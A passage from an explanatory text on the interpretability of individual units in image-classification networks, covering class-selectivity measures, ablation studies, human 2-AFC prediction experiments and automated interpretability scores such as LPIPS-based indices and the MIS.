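Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 channels in conv5, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 units in fc7. Fc6 and fc7 are fully connected layers, whose units work like the neurons of an MLP.

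By some measures, many units were highly selective. In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9 and 14 had a precision above 0.9. But no unit in any of the three layers was localist, and the highest recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, for unit 255 in fc7, which responds to monarch butterflies and has a precision of 0.97. For 92% of the monarch images, some image of another class activated this unit more.

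Unit 1199 in fc6 resembles the invented ladder unit. Of its top 60 images, 59 show monarchs, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But the dataset has 1,241 images of monarchs, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images gives a hit rate of 5%. The unit doesn't respond to 72 of the monarch images. It reaches its maximum informedness of 0.82 at a lower threshold that admits many more monarchs, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above that threshold aren't monarchs.

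They call this last figure a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of wrong images among those above the threshold, not the false-alarm rate *F* used in informedness. If *H* − *F* is 0.82, *F* can't exceed 0.18. The share of wrong images is so high mainly because only about one image in 580 shows a monarch. The unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, also responds to monarchs. Its *F* is at most 0.09, but 9% of the 720,000 other images is about 65,000, far more than the 1,241 monarch images. At most about 98% of the images above the threshold would then be wrong, so the reported 99% looks slightly too high, but a low *F* can still accompany a high share of wrong images when the class is rare.

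The measures also agreed poorly across units. The correlation between precision and CCMAS was 0.38, and the other pairs of measures correlated at 0.30 or less. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had only 11 images of its class among its top 100. CCMAS often fails to single out one class. In fc7, the mean CCMAS was 0.848 for each unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was the orangutan, which made up 14% of them.

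Gale and colleagues then tested whether people recognise objects in feature visualizations. They generated 100 images for each unit, and five or six volunteers judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class. When volunteers agreed on an object for a conv5 unit, it never matched the class with the highest CCMAS. The volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the low figures don't mean people found the other units incomprehensible.

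To check newer networks, Gale and colleagues examined 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. No unit had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and the bus unit with the highest IoU in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had none. They conclude that convolutional networks for image classification do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

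### What counts as a detector

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One could reserve the term for grandmother cells, or extend it to any unit that, at some threshold, catches most of a class and responds to its members more often than to anything else. They think 8% recall at perfect precision is too low to call a unit a detector, though they accept that some units respond to features that are more common in one class than in others.

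People who use "detector" in a weaker sense can reply that a unit only has to provide good evidence that an object is present. Many units do well by this standard. A random sample of 100 images from the bus test would contain 0.3 buses on average, while the top 100 images for one VGG-16 unit contain 45, or 150 times as many. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 has an informedness of about 0.71, since its balanced accuracy, the average of *H* and 1 − *F*, is 85.6%. The later layers combine hundreds of such units, so no single unit has to be reliable. ImageNet's single labels also exaggerate the errors, since a response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm.

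This reply reasonably describes what the network can do with a unit, but it is less helpful for interpretability, where an observer should be able to predict from a label when the unit responds. Someone who knew unit 1199 only as "the monarch detector" would be wrong about most of the images that activate it.

### Removing units one at a time

A unit can be selective for a class without contributing anything to the network's output. Researchers test whether a network depends on a unit by ablating it. They set the unit's output to zero for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much performance falls.

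Morcos and colleagues ablated single units in three networks: an MLP that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's CCMAS with how much removing it changed the network's loss, a measure of its error on test images. In the MLP the rank correlation was 0.095, so selective units were hardly more important than others. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ResNet-50, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

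The same study found that networks that generalise well depend less on single units. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster as more units were removed. Batch normalization, which reduced the number of detectors in Network Dissection, made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation and lowered their class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues warn that trying to understand a network by studying its highly selective units may be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for classes, and say the results may not carry over to units selective for other features.

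In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18, and also measured the drop in accuracy for each class. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

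In this network, too, removing the more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. A simple model given a unit's selectivity for every class correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

Picking out the worst-hit class exaggerates a unit's importance somewhat, because one of the 365 classes will always come out worst, even if only by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random directions in the same layer, each a mixture of many units. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they ablated individual units, so the specialisation isn't just an artefact of taking the maximum.

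### How the two results fit together

When all classes have the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops for the individual classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 50 / 365, or 0.14 points. Removing a less selective unit that lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 points has a larger overall effect. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to find units that matter a lot for a few classes. Accuracy on some classes also rises slightly when a unit is removed, which partly offsets the drop on others.

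This explanation works best for networks with many classes. With only ten, as in CIFAR-10, a 50-point loss in one class would still lower overall accuracy by 5 points. For the smaller networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, redundancy may matter more. If three units carry similar information, removing any one of them has little effect, even if the network depends heavily on that information.

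Bau and colleagues dealt with redundancy by removing several units at once. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from all others. They ranked the units on training images and tested the effect of removing them on separate images, so chance differences in the ranking couldn't inflate the result. For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

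| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, the network could barely recognise them, though it did almost as well as before on scenes in general. With only those 20 units, it still recognised ski resorts but very little else. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by 3.6 points.

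Bau and colleagues removed units from a network that generates pictures of churches, choosing the units by their label instead of their measured importance. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3%, and the network filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows. This is good evidence that the labels captured something about what these units do, at least as a group.

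### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation has a limitation that per-class measurements don't remove. It shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the rest of the network learned to rely on, but the network might have managed equally well if it had never developed selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

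$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean selectivity}.$$

Mean selectivity is the CCMAS averaged over the units in each layer, then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reached 51.6% accuracy with a mean selectivity of 0.35 when trained without a penalty on selectivity. A penalty that reduced selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%, and one that reduced it to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as without the penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%. Rewarding selectivity always reduced accuracy, and at the strongest setting the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

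A network might respond to the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective directions and found that these also became less selective, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

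This doesn't contradict the per-class losses, because a network can depend on its bed unit even if a different training run would have produced an equally accurate network without one. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that it is important for learning during the first few passes through the data.

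### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that research on single units has relied too much on intuition. A striking picture of what activates a unit can lead people to make three assumptions that each need a separate test: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour in general, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

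They rewrite one claim several times to show how to improve it. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague for any result to refute. "If feature selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but finding some wouldn't show that the network uses them. A better claim is that removing selective neurons lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons, for example, will lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of units, in which case removing a curve-selective direction that combines many units should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

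By this standard, a count of the detectors in a layer supports only a weak claim, because it shows that units matching a concept exist but not that they do anything. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues come much closer to supporting the strongest claim, since they link a unit's selectivity to losses of accuracy on particular classes. But they compared units with random directions, while the rival hypothesis concerns directions chosen for their selectivity, which would be much harder for single units to outperform.

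### Recent work on groups of units

More recent studies often ablate groups of units, which is less vulnerable to redundancy. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identifies connected units in vision transformers that represent a concept together. Removing these circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies Topo-Omni, a model whose units lie on a sheet so that similar ones tend to be neighbours. The study suppressed the 10% of vision-encoder units most selective for faces, and concluded from the effect on accuracy that the model needs them to recognise faces.

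Such results describe the group and reveal little about its members. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives an example from language models, where removing a single neuron typically had an effect too small to distinguish from rounding error. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects added up to a slight improvement, but removing the whole group made the model worse in 90% of cases. If vision networks behave similarly, adding up the results of single ablations won't give the importance of a group.

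### Selective, important and understood

The ladder unit shows that a unit can be selective for a class and yet be understood as something else. It counts as a fire-engine unit by its CCMAS, but an observer who looked beyond the top 60 images would also see cranes, and could work out that the unit responds to ladders. That observer would probably do well at choosing which of two new images activates the unit more. Neither the CCMAS nor the observer's success shows whether the network would recognise fewer fire engines without the unit.

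Bau and colleagues have some evidence on how a unit's importance relates to how easily it can be understood. In their VGG-16, units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoU scores with labelled concepts than units that were important for one class or none. This makes sense if a snow detector helps to recognise many kinds of scene, while a unit that serves a single class responds to a mixture of features peculiar to that class. It would also mean that the units most specialised for one class tend to be harder to describe. But the result comes from one layer of one network, and a low IoU doesn't always mean that a unit is hard to understand.

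Strong activation doesn't imply importance either. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) finds that in the late layers of the vision transformer ViT-B, the most strongly activated features increasingly differ from those that drive the classification, and some of the most active ones work against it. Someone who studies a unit's positive exemplars may therefore understand when the unit responds and still be wrong about whether its response makes the network's answer more or less likely.

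## Whether people can predict a unit's response

A person who understands a unit should be able to predict which images activate it. The two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC) task tests this by having people choose which of two new images activates the unit more. The task does not need labels or classes, so a unit that responds to vertical rails can score as well as one that responds to dogs, if people notice the rails.

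### One trial

Suppose a unit responds to stripes. The participant sees nine positive reference images on the right of the screen, such as striped shirts, awnings and a zebra, and nine negative ones on the left, mostly open sky and bare walls. Two query images, a striped deckchair and a foggy lake, appear in the middle, and the participant decides which one belongs with the images on the right. The numbers 1 to 3 appear next to each query. Clicking the 3 beside the deckchair records both the choice and high confidence. A green frame then appears around the deckchair to show that the answer was correct.

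Participants don't need to know what a unit is. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) told lay participants that the references were a computer program's "favorite images" and "non-favorite images". The references can be photographs or feature visualizations, but the queries are always photographs. When the references are feature visualizations, the negative ones are optimised to make the unit's activation as low as possible.

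The human interpretability score (HIS) of a unit *u* is the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{HIS}_u = \frac{\text{correct answers about } u}{\text{all answers about } u}.$$

Someone who guesses is right half the time, so the nominal chance level is 0.5. A perfect score is 1, and a score clearly below 0.5 would mean that the explanation misleads people.

With few answers per unit, the score is quite noisy. If each of 30 participants has an 80% chance of answering correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 30} \approx 0.07$. Chance could easily explain the gap between a unit with 26 correct answers, which scores 0.87, and one with 22, which scores 0.73. Averages over many units are much more precise.

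### Photographs against feature visualizations

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to test whether feature visualizations help people understand units. They included photographs only as a simple baseline.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels of GoogLeNet. The experimenters chose 36 of the channels at random and the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Each participant saw every channel three times with different queries, once with photographs as references, once with feature visualizations and once with no references. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and used 80 randomly chosen channels. It also varied the number of references and whether they included negative ones.

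| Experiment | References | Photographs | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 positive, 9 negative | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second | 9 positive, 9 negative | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second | 1 positive | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |

The margins are two standard errors. Without references, participants were close to chance, so they couldn't reliably infer the answer from the queries alone. Feature visualizations clearly helped, but photographs helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

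The result for feature visualizations is less stable than the result for photographs, since it fell by ten points between two experiments with the same display. Expertise probably doesn't explain the drop, because experts and lay people performed about equally well. Performance was also similar whether or not the experimenters had picked a channel for its clear visualizations. This partly addresses the common worry that publications show only the clearest pictures, though only nine of the channels were hand-picked.

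The best explanation can differ from unit to unit. For one channel in layer mixed4d, only four of the ten participants answered correctly with feature visualizations, but nine did with photographs. For a channel in mixed5b it was the other way round. But with ten answers per channel, some such cases will occur by chance. Borowski and colleagues also found that participants did well when the references showed clear parts of objects or simple shapes. They struggled when the references varied a lot, when the decisive detail was small, such as an eye, or when a query had something in common with both sets. For some channels, the experimenters couldn't tell how participants had found the right answer.

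One possible objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage, because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualization had claimed it shows more precisely what a unit responds to, so it should have helped here too. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict activations, but a participant can predict them without knowing what causes them. The photographs that most activate a unit that detects feathers will nearly all show birds, so a participant who concludes that the unit detects birds will answer most trials correctly.

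### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) therefore tested whether people know which part of an image matters to a unit. Participants had to predict how covering a region, such as a dog's head, would change the unit's activation. Guessing that the feather unit responds to birds is no longer enough, since covering the beak should matter much less than covering the wing.

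Participants were right 68 ± 4% of the time with feature visualizations and 60 ± 3% without them. The baseline is above 50% presumably because people can guess that the main object matters more than the background. The visualizations closed only a fifth of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy (8 of 40 points), whereas in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues they closed almost two thirds of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the fractions aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people learn more from visualizations about which images activate a unit than about why.

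Feature visualizations also gave no substantial advantage over the other kinds of images in the experiment. This is disappointing because the method is supposed to isolate the cause of an activation better than photographs do.

### From the laboratory to crowd workers

In their 2023 study of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the original 2-AFC task online instead of in a laboratory, recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They drew 84 units from each model by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, which stops wide layers from dominating the sample.

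Each participant had to complete at least five practice trials, then did 40 real trials, each about a different unit, and five catch trials with obvious answers. Participants received feedback after every trial, but because no unit appeared twice, they could use it to learn the task but not to learn about a particular unit. Each combination of model and explanation type had 63 participants and 84 units, which gave 63 × 40 / 84 = 30 answers per unit.

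The procedure for choosing images determines what the score measures. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the photographs in the ImageNet training set by activation. They set aside the top 180 as possible positive references and used the next 20 as positive queries. They then split the 180 into nine groups of 20 by activation and took one reference from each group for every trial, so that the references were similar in strength from one trial to the next. They chose the negative images in the same way from the other end of the ranking. Spreading the answers over several sets of images keeps a single odd photograph from deciding a unit's score.

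Crowd workers may click at random to finish quickly, so the study admitted only people with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. It then excluded anyone who got more than one catch trial wrong, spent less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds on the task, or chose the image in the same position in over 90% of trials. Of 133,310 answers, 76,000 passed all the checks. Another 10,570 were rejected only because the worker had already taken part. The scores therefore describe experienced and attentive workers. This is reasonable for measuring what an explanation *can* convey, though a less careful group would score lower.

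With photographs as references, average accuracy was about 80% for all nine models. Accuracy was again lower with feature visualizations, in every model tested with them. The study left them out for vision transformers because it found no well-justified way to generate them. With photographs, more confident answers were more often correct for almost all models, but with feature visualizations this held for two models at most. People apparently have trouble judging whether they have understood a feature visualization.

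Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). It covers 767 units and contains the choice, confidence and reaction time for each answer, and the images that participants saw. Scores varied considerably between units of the same model. The study tested whether units are easier to understand if their response is concentrated in one place in the image, and whether rarely active units are easier because they respond to something specific. Neither property predicted the scores. For contrast within the activation map, the rank correlations lay between −0.24 and 0.14 across the convolutional models.

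The dataset was mainly meant to help researchers develop a measure that needs no participants, which the MIS later provided. The crowd workers in the study cost about $12,000. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network, the same way would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

### Harder queries

Both studies made the task as easy as possible. The positive queries in the 2023 study ranked between 181st and 200th out of about 1.28 million images, in the top 0.016%. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme images to estimate how much an explanation could help at best, and warned that less extreme queries might give a different result.

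Zimmermann and colleagues then tried less extreme queries with two models, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and Clip ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture but was trained on 400 million captioned images. The references stayed at the extremes, while the queries moved towards the middle of the ranking by the amounts shown in the table. Its last column assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, which real units do only roughly, and that the negative query lies equally far from the other end.

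| Level | Percentile of the positive query | Images that activate the unit more | Gap between the two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 99.98th | Under 200 | 7.2 standard deviations |
| Medium | 99th | 12,800 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th | 64,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th | 192,000 | 2.1 |

With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply at the medium level and kept falling at the harder ones. With feature visualizations, it was already close to chance at the medium level. The size of a unit's drop had little to do with its score at the easy level, so units that people understood well there didn't necessarily remain easy. By mistake, the levels didn't all use the same units, but the result was much the same for the 63 units they shared.

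At the medium level, participants have to tell an image at the 99th percentile from one near the bottom of the ranking. The first image still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do, so if people often fail this test, they understand only a small part of the unit's behaviour.

There are at least two possible reasons for the drop. One is that the unit responds to something different at moderate activations than it does at the top. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units form a single smooth hump, without the separate peak at the end that one might expect if the extreme images were a distinct group. This is fairly weak evidence, because GoogLeNet wasn't one of the models in the experiment and a smooth distribution can hide a gradual change in what the images show. Network Dissection's horse unit, which also responds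 more weakly to brown things, could well have a single smooth hump. An observer who saw only its top images would say "horses" and do badly on queries such as a brown sofa paired with a blue one.

The unit may instead respond to the same thing throughout, but when there is too little of it for people to notice. At the very hard level, the stripe unit's queries might be a street and a kitchen, with no obvious stripes in either. The street may activate the unit more because of a distant fence. A participant could know exactly what the unit detects and still have to guess. In that case, the low accuracy reflects the limits of human vision more than a lack of understanding.

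The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both probably apply to some units. Either way, a high HIS on extreme images is evidence that the images that produce the strongest responses share something people can recognise, but not that people could predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph. With unit 1199, AlexNet's supposed monarch detector, participants would probably find the easy trials trivial but often misjudge moderate activations.

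How serious this is depends on how the network uses moderate activations, which the 2-AFC task doesn't measure. The extremes may be the part worth understanding if later layers react mostly to strong activations, but if many moderate activations add up to influence the output, someone who knows only the extremes misses much of what the unit contributes.

### Better explanations

Low accuracy can also result from a poor explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the units in their study may be more interpretable than the scores indicate, and that a better method of explaining them may not exist yet.

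Feature visualizations have problems besides their modest scores. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues showed that they can mislead and aren't guaranteed to be reliable. Borowski and colleagues had already found that their optimised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did, so the images show how a unit behaves far outside its usual range. When they stopped the optimisation early to match the activations of photographs, the results hardly resembled meaningful features. A convincing feature visualization still needs to be checked against the unit's response to real images, and the 2-AFC task is one way to do that.

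Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that both standard kinds of explanation are biased. Optimised images may look unlike anything natural. When photographs are chosen by an activation cut-off, a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them, because high activations are rare and most of the chosen images lie only just above the cut-off.

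They propose to describe a unit by how it shifts the distribution of natural images. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an image *x* among natural images and *s*(*x*) its activation. Instead of excluding every image below a cut-off, they reweight all of them:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β sets how strongly the unit's preference counts. If β is 0.3, an image with an activation of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of an image with an activation of 0, while an image with an activation of 5 gets about 4.5 times the weight. Moderate responses thus remain in the picture. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions whose average activation reaches a given level, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

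In an artificial two-dimensional example, they compared this reweighting rule with a cut-off that gave the same average activation. At one setting, the cut-off shifted 42% of the probability away from the original distribution, compared with 31% for the reweighting. Raising the target activation slightly also changed the cut-off distribution about twice as much as the reweighted one. To produce images, they used the activation to steer a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They tested this on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, using directions from a variant of the sparse autoencoder as units.

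This approach suits the difficulty experiment because references that include moderate responses might help people with moderate queries. Repeating the experiment with such references would be an easy way to test this. But as with earlier generative methods, some of what the images show may come from the diffusion model rather than the unit.

### Answering by elimination

Three participants in the first studies by Borowski and colleagues stressed how much the negative references had helped them. Some explained that if one query clearly belonged with the negative references, the other had to be the answer. Colin and colleagues consider this a basic flaw of the task. In their example, the negative references and one of the queries show corn. A participant can tell that the unit doesn't detect corn and pick the other query, even though it is hard to say what the positive references have in common.

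To find out how much elimination helps, they ran a control experiment with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They replaced the positive references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. Participants who relied only on the positive references would have to guess.

Participants who saw only negative references were right more often than chance for both networks. For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Accuracy was higher for ResNet-50 perhaps because its negative exemplars resemble each other more, which would make it easier to spot a query that belongs with them.

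This result means that an HIS of 0.6 may reflect no understanding of what activates a unit, and that the same score can mean different things for different models. Colin and colleagues also claim that correcting for the baseline reverses the order of the two models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. After subtracting each model's baseline, Colin and colleagues report 27 points for ViT-B/32 and 23 for ResNet-50, though the rounded percentages give 26.4 for ViT-B/32.

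Subtraction is not the only way to correct for a baseline, however, and probably not the best. Suppose a participant understands the positive references with probability *k* and then always answers correctly. Otherwise the participant falls back on elimination and is right with probability *b*, the baseline. The overall accuracy *A* is then

$$A = k + (1-k)\,b, \quad\text{which gives}\quad k = \frac{A-b}{1-b}.$$

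Subtracting the baseline $b$ from the accuracy $A$ gives $A - b = k(1-b)$, which shrinks as the baseline rises even if understanding stays the same. A model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative positive references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
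| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference divided by the remaining headroom | 0.575 | 0.569 |

The last row is calculated from the published percentages and is not reported by Colin and colleagues. By this measure, the two models are almost exactly tied. The gap between them is much smaller than the uncertainty from the baselines alone. ResNet-50's score ranges from 0.55 to 0.59 across the confidence interval for its baseline, and the range for ViT-B/32 is nearly identical.

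Even the 3.4-point gap under subtraction is uncertain. If every answer counts as independent, its 95% margin is about 3.7 points, and the true margin must be larger because some units are easier than others. The control experiment gives good reason to doubt that ResNet-50 is more interpretable than ViT-B/32, but not enough evidence to conclude that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

The formula makes the questionable assumptions that people use elimination only when they fail to understand the positive references, and that they eliminate equally well in both experiments. In the control, the positive references looked like random photographs. Some participants may have tried and failed to match a query to them, which would make the baseline too low. Others may have noticed that the right-hand side was useless and paid more attention to the left than they would in a normal trial, which would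 make the baseline too high.

### Whether knowing what a unit ignores is understanding

A person who correctly predicts that corn won't activate a unit has learned something true about it, although Colin and colleagues treat elimination as a way to avoid understanding the unit. A full account of a unit would cover the images that give low activations as well as those that give high ones. For some units, the two kinds of image are equally informative. If a unit's activation is high for round things and low for angular ones, someone who has learned only that angular things lower it understands half of the contrast.

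How much the negative side matters also depends on what the network does with it. Borowski and colleagues took the activations of GoogLeNet's channels before the nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. At this point, an image of corn may have a value of −8 and one of a plain wall −1, but the next layer receives zero for both. The negative exemplars are the images with the most negative values, so the network discards the difference between them and other inactive images. In layers whose negative values pass on to the next layer, the two images have different effects.

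Knowing what a unit responds to also helps with more images than knowing what it doesn't respond to. Knowing that the stripe unit responds to stripes helps with any pair of images in which one has more stripes, while knowing that it doesn't respond to corn helps only when one of the images shows corn, and few photographs do. This difference doesn't show up in the 2-AFC task because the task always takes the negative query from the same extreme end of the ranking as the negative references, which makes elimination work unusually well.

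It therefore seems reasonable to count knowing what a unit ignores as part of understanding it, but not as a substitute for the rest. An experimenter could separate the two in the score by replacing the negative query with a random photograph. This would seldom resemble the negative references, so participants would have to rely mostly on the positive ones. Colin and colleagues went further and dropped the choice between two images, asking people instead to point to what a unit detects or describe it in words.

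## Replacing the participants with an image-similarity model

Scoring every unit with the 2-AFC task is expensive even for a small network. But the task consists of comparing images, which software can also do. An image-similarity model takes two images and returns a number for how alike they look. With such a model, a researcher can measure how much a unit's top images resemble one another, or run the 2-AFC task without participants.

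### The interpretability index

Klindt and colleagues take the five images that activate a unit *u* most, compare every pair and average the results. They call this the interpretability index. With *M* = 5 images $x_1, \dots, x_M$, it is

$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k).$$

Their printed formula has 1/*M* in front of the sums, although they describe the index as an average. Since *M* is always 5, the difference multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't affect comparisons between scores. The terms with *j* = *k*, which compare an image with itself, don't affect comparisons either, because they add the same amount to every score.

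They tried three measures of similarity:

- **Colour** compares the average colours of the two images.
- **LPIPS** (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a convolutional network such as AlexNet and adds up the differences between their activation maps at several layers, using learned weights.
- **Labels** gives 1 if the images belong to the same class and 0 otherwise.

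When similarity is based on class labels, the index is close to the precision measure of class selectivity. If the top five images show four dogs and a cat, six of the ten pairs match, so the average over distinct pairs is 0.6, while the precision is 0.8. Like precision, the label-based index would give a low score to a curve detector, whose top images come from many classes. LPIPS could in principle rate those images as similar because they share curves.

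To compare LPIPS with people, Klindt and colleagues used it to complete the 2-AFC task with images from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. For each query, they used LPIPS to find the most similar of the nine positive references. They then chose the query with the closer match and checked whether the participants had chosen it too. They report the agreement as an area under the curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and was lower in the later ones. LPIPS compares activation maps position by position, so it probably detects a shared colour or texture better than it detects the similarity between, say, two dogs in different poses.

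An AUC of 0.71 is modest, and Klindt and colleagues call LPIPS only a good first proxy for human perception. Their later analysis of artificial networks searched for directions that are easier to interpret than single units, and they limited most of it to an early layer for this reason. The evidence is also weaker because the human answers concern a network trained on ImageNet, while the search used one trained on CIFAR-10, and because the comparison tested choices between queries, not the index itself. Klindt and colleagues considered using the simulated accuracy as their score instead of the index, but it was often at or near 100% and so separated the units less well.

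### From similarities to a probability

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel keeps the whole 2-AFC task, including the negative references, which Klindt and colleagues left out. It also scores each trial as a probability rather than as right or wrong, so two units can get different scores even if the similarity model solves every trial for both.

Each trial has a positive query $q^+$, a negative query $q^-$, nine positive references $E^+$ and nine negative references $E^-$. Let $f(q, e)$ be the similarity of a query and a reference. The calculation starts by averaging a query's similarity to the *K* = 9 images in one set:

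$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e).$$

The next step subtracts the query's similarity to the negative references from its similarity to the positive ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

The subtraction matters because some images resemble almost everything a little, so a high $s(q, E^+)$ is informative only if the query resembles the positive references more than the negative ones.

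Both queries may still lean towards the same side. If a striped deckchair and a foggy lake both look more like the positive references, the right choice is the one that leans further. The calculation therefore takes the difference between the queries:

$$D = \Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-).$$

The choice is correct whenever *D* is positive. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, then converts *D* into a probability between 0 and 1, with a parameter α that controls how steeply the probability rises:

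$$p = \sigma(\alpha D).$$

If *D* is zero, *p* is 0.5, the same as guessing. The MIS is the average of *p* over *N* = 20 trials with different images:

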